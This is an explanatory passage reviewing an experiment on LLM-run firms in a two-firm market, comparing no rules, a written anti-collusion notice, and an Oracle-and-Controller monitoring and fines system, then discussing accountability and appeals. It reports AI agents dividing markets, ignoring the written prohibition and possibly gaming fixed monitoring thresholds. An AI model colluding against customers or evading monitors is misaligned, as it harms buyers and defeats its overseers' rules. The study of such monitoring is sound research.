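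One can use the prices and costs that Lin and colleagues reported to calculate how much the firms gain if each makes only its cheaper product. The price of each product is 100 dollars minus half a dollar for every unit sold. Each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can make 60 units and earn 1,800 dollars, about 356 more.

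Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give pS ≥ Δπ as a sufficient condition for deterrence, where Δπ is the gain from collusion per round, p is the chance that evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss once it does. If p were one half, the sanction would have to cost a firm about 711 dollars to meet this condition.

The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a fixed notice prohibiting collusion and market division. In the third, a program called the Oracle checked output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program, the Controller, could then move a firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines of 35 to 100 per cent of its profits for the round, and finally to a temporary suspension. Firms could return to good standing by diversifying. A public file called the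 manifest defined this system, including what the Controller could do, and a permanent log recorded every sanction.

In three pairs of firms, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, each firm used a different one of these models. Each pair played 15 runs under each arrangement, for a total of 90 runs per arrangement. The collusion score ranges from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

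| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Monitoring and sanctions lowered the average collusion score for all six pairs. The written prohibition had little effect, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it (3.60) than without any rules (2.93). The threat of sanctions alone didn't make firms comply, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one enforcement action. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

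The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under the sanctions also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify, whereas the written prohibition never changed. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback.

The collusion score also measures concentration and specialisation, which the Oracle was monitoring. The results therefore show that firms did less of what the institution punished, but they don't show how much customers gained. Because the fines also reduced profits, lower profits may not mean lower prices. The designers need to measure the goal separately from compliance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real competition.

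Neither paper treats the institution as an agent. The agents are the firms, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues identify the institution with the manifest. Pierucci and colleagues place the institution outside the agents' code and describe the designer's task as finding the best arrangement of states and sanctions. The manifest stayed the same throughout each run, so its rules would have stayed in force even if fines had made collusion worse. That counts against calling the manifest an agent under the test of Kenton and colleagues. The researchers had adapted the manifest beforehand by trying several versions and dropping those that failed to reduce severe market division.

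Treating the institution as a tool does not settle who is responsible for a wrongful fine. A firm in the experiment could recover its standing by waiting or by changing its output, but it could not argue that the Oracle had made a mistake. In their chapter *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, revised 2026), Boer and Sileno argue that designing an AI system with social consequences also distributes powers, duties and opportunities to contest decisions. By that standard, the lack of an appeal process would be a flaw in any version of the system used in a real market.

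*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) similarly treats accountability for an artificial agent's actions as separate from how well the agent behaves. The log in the experiment would help an investigator trace a mistaken fine to the evidence and the rule behind it, but someone would still need the power to cancel the fine and a duty to look into the complaint.
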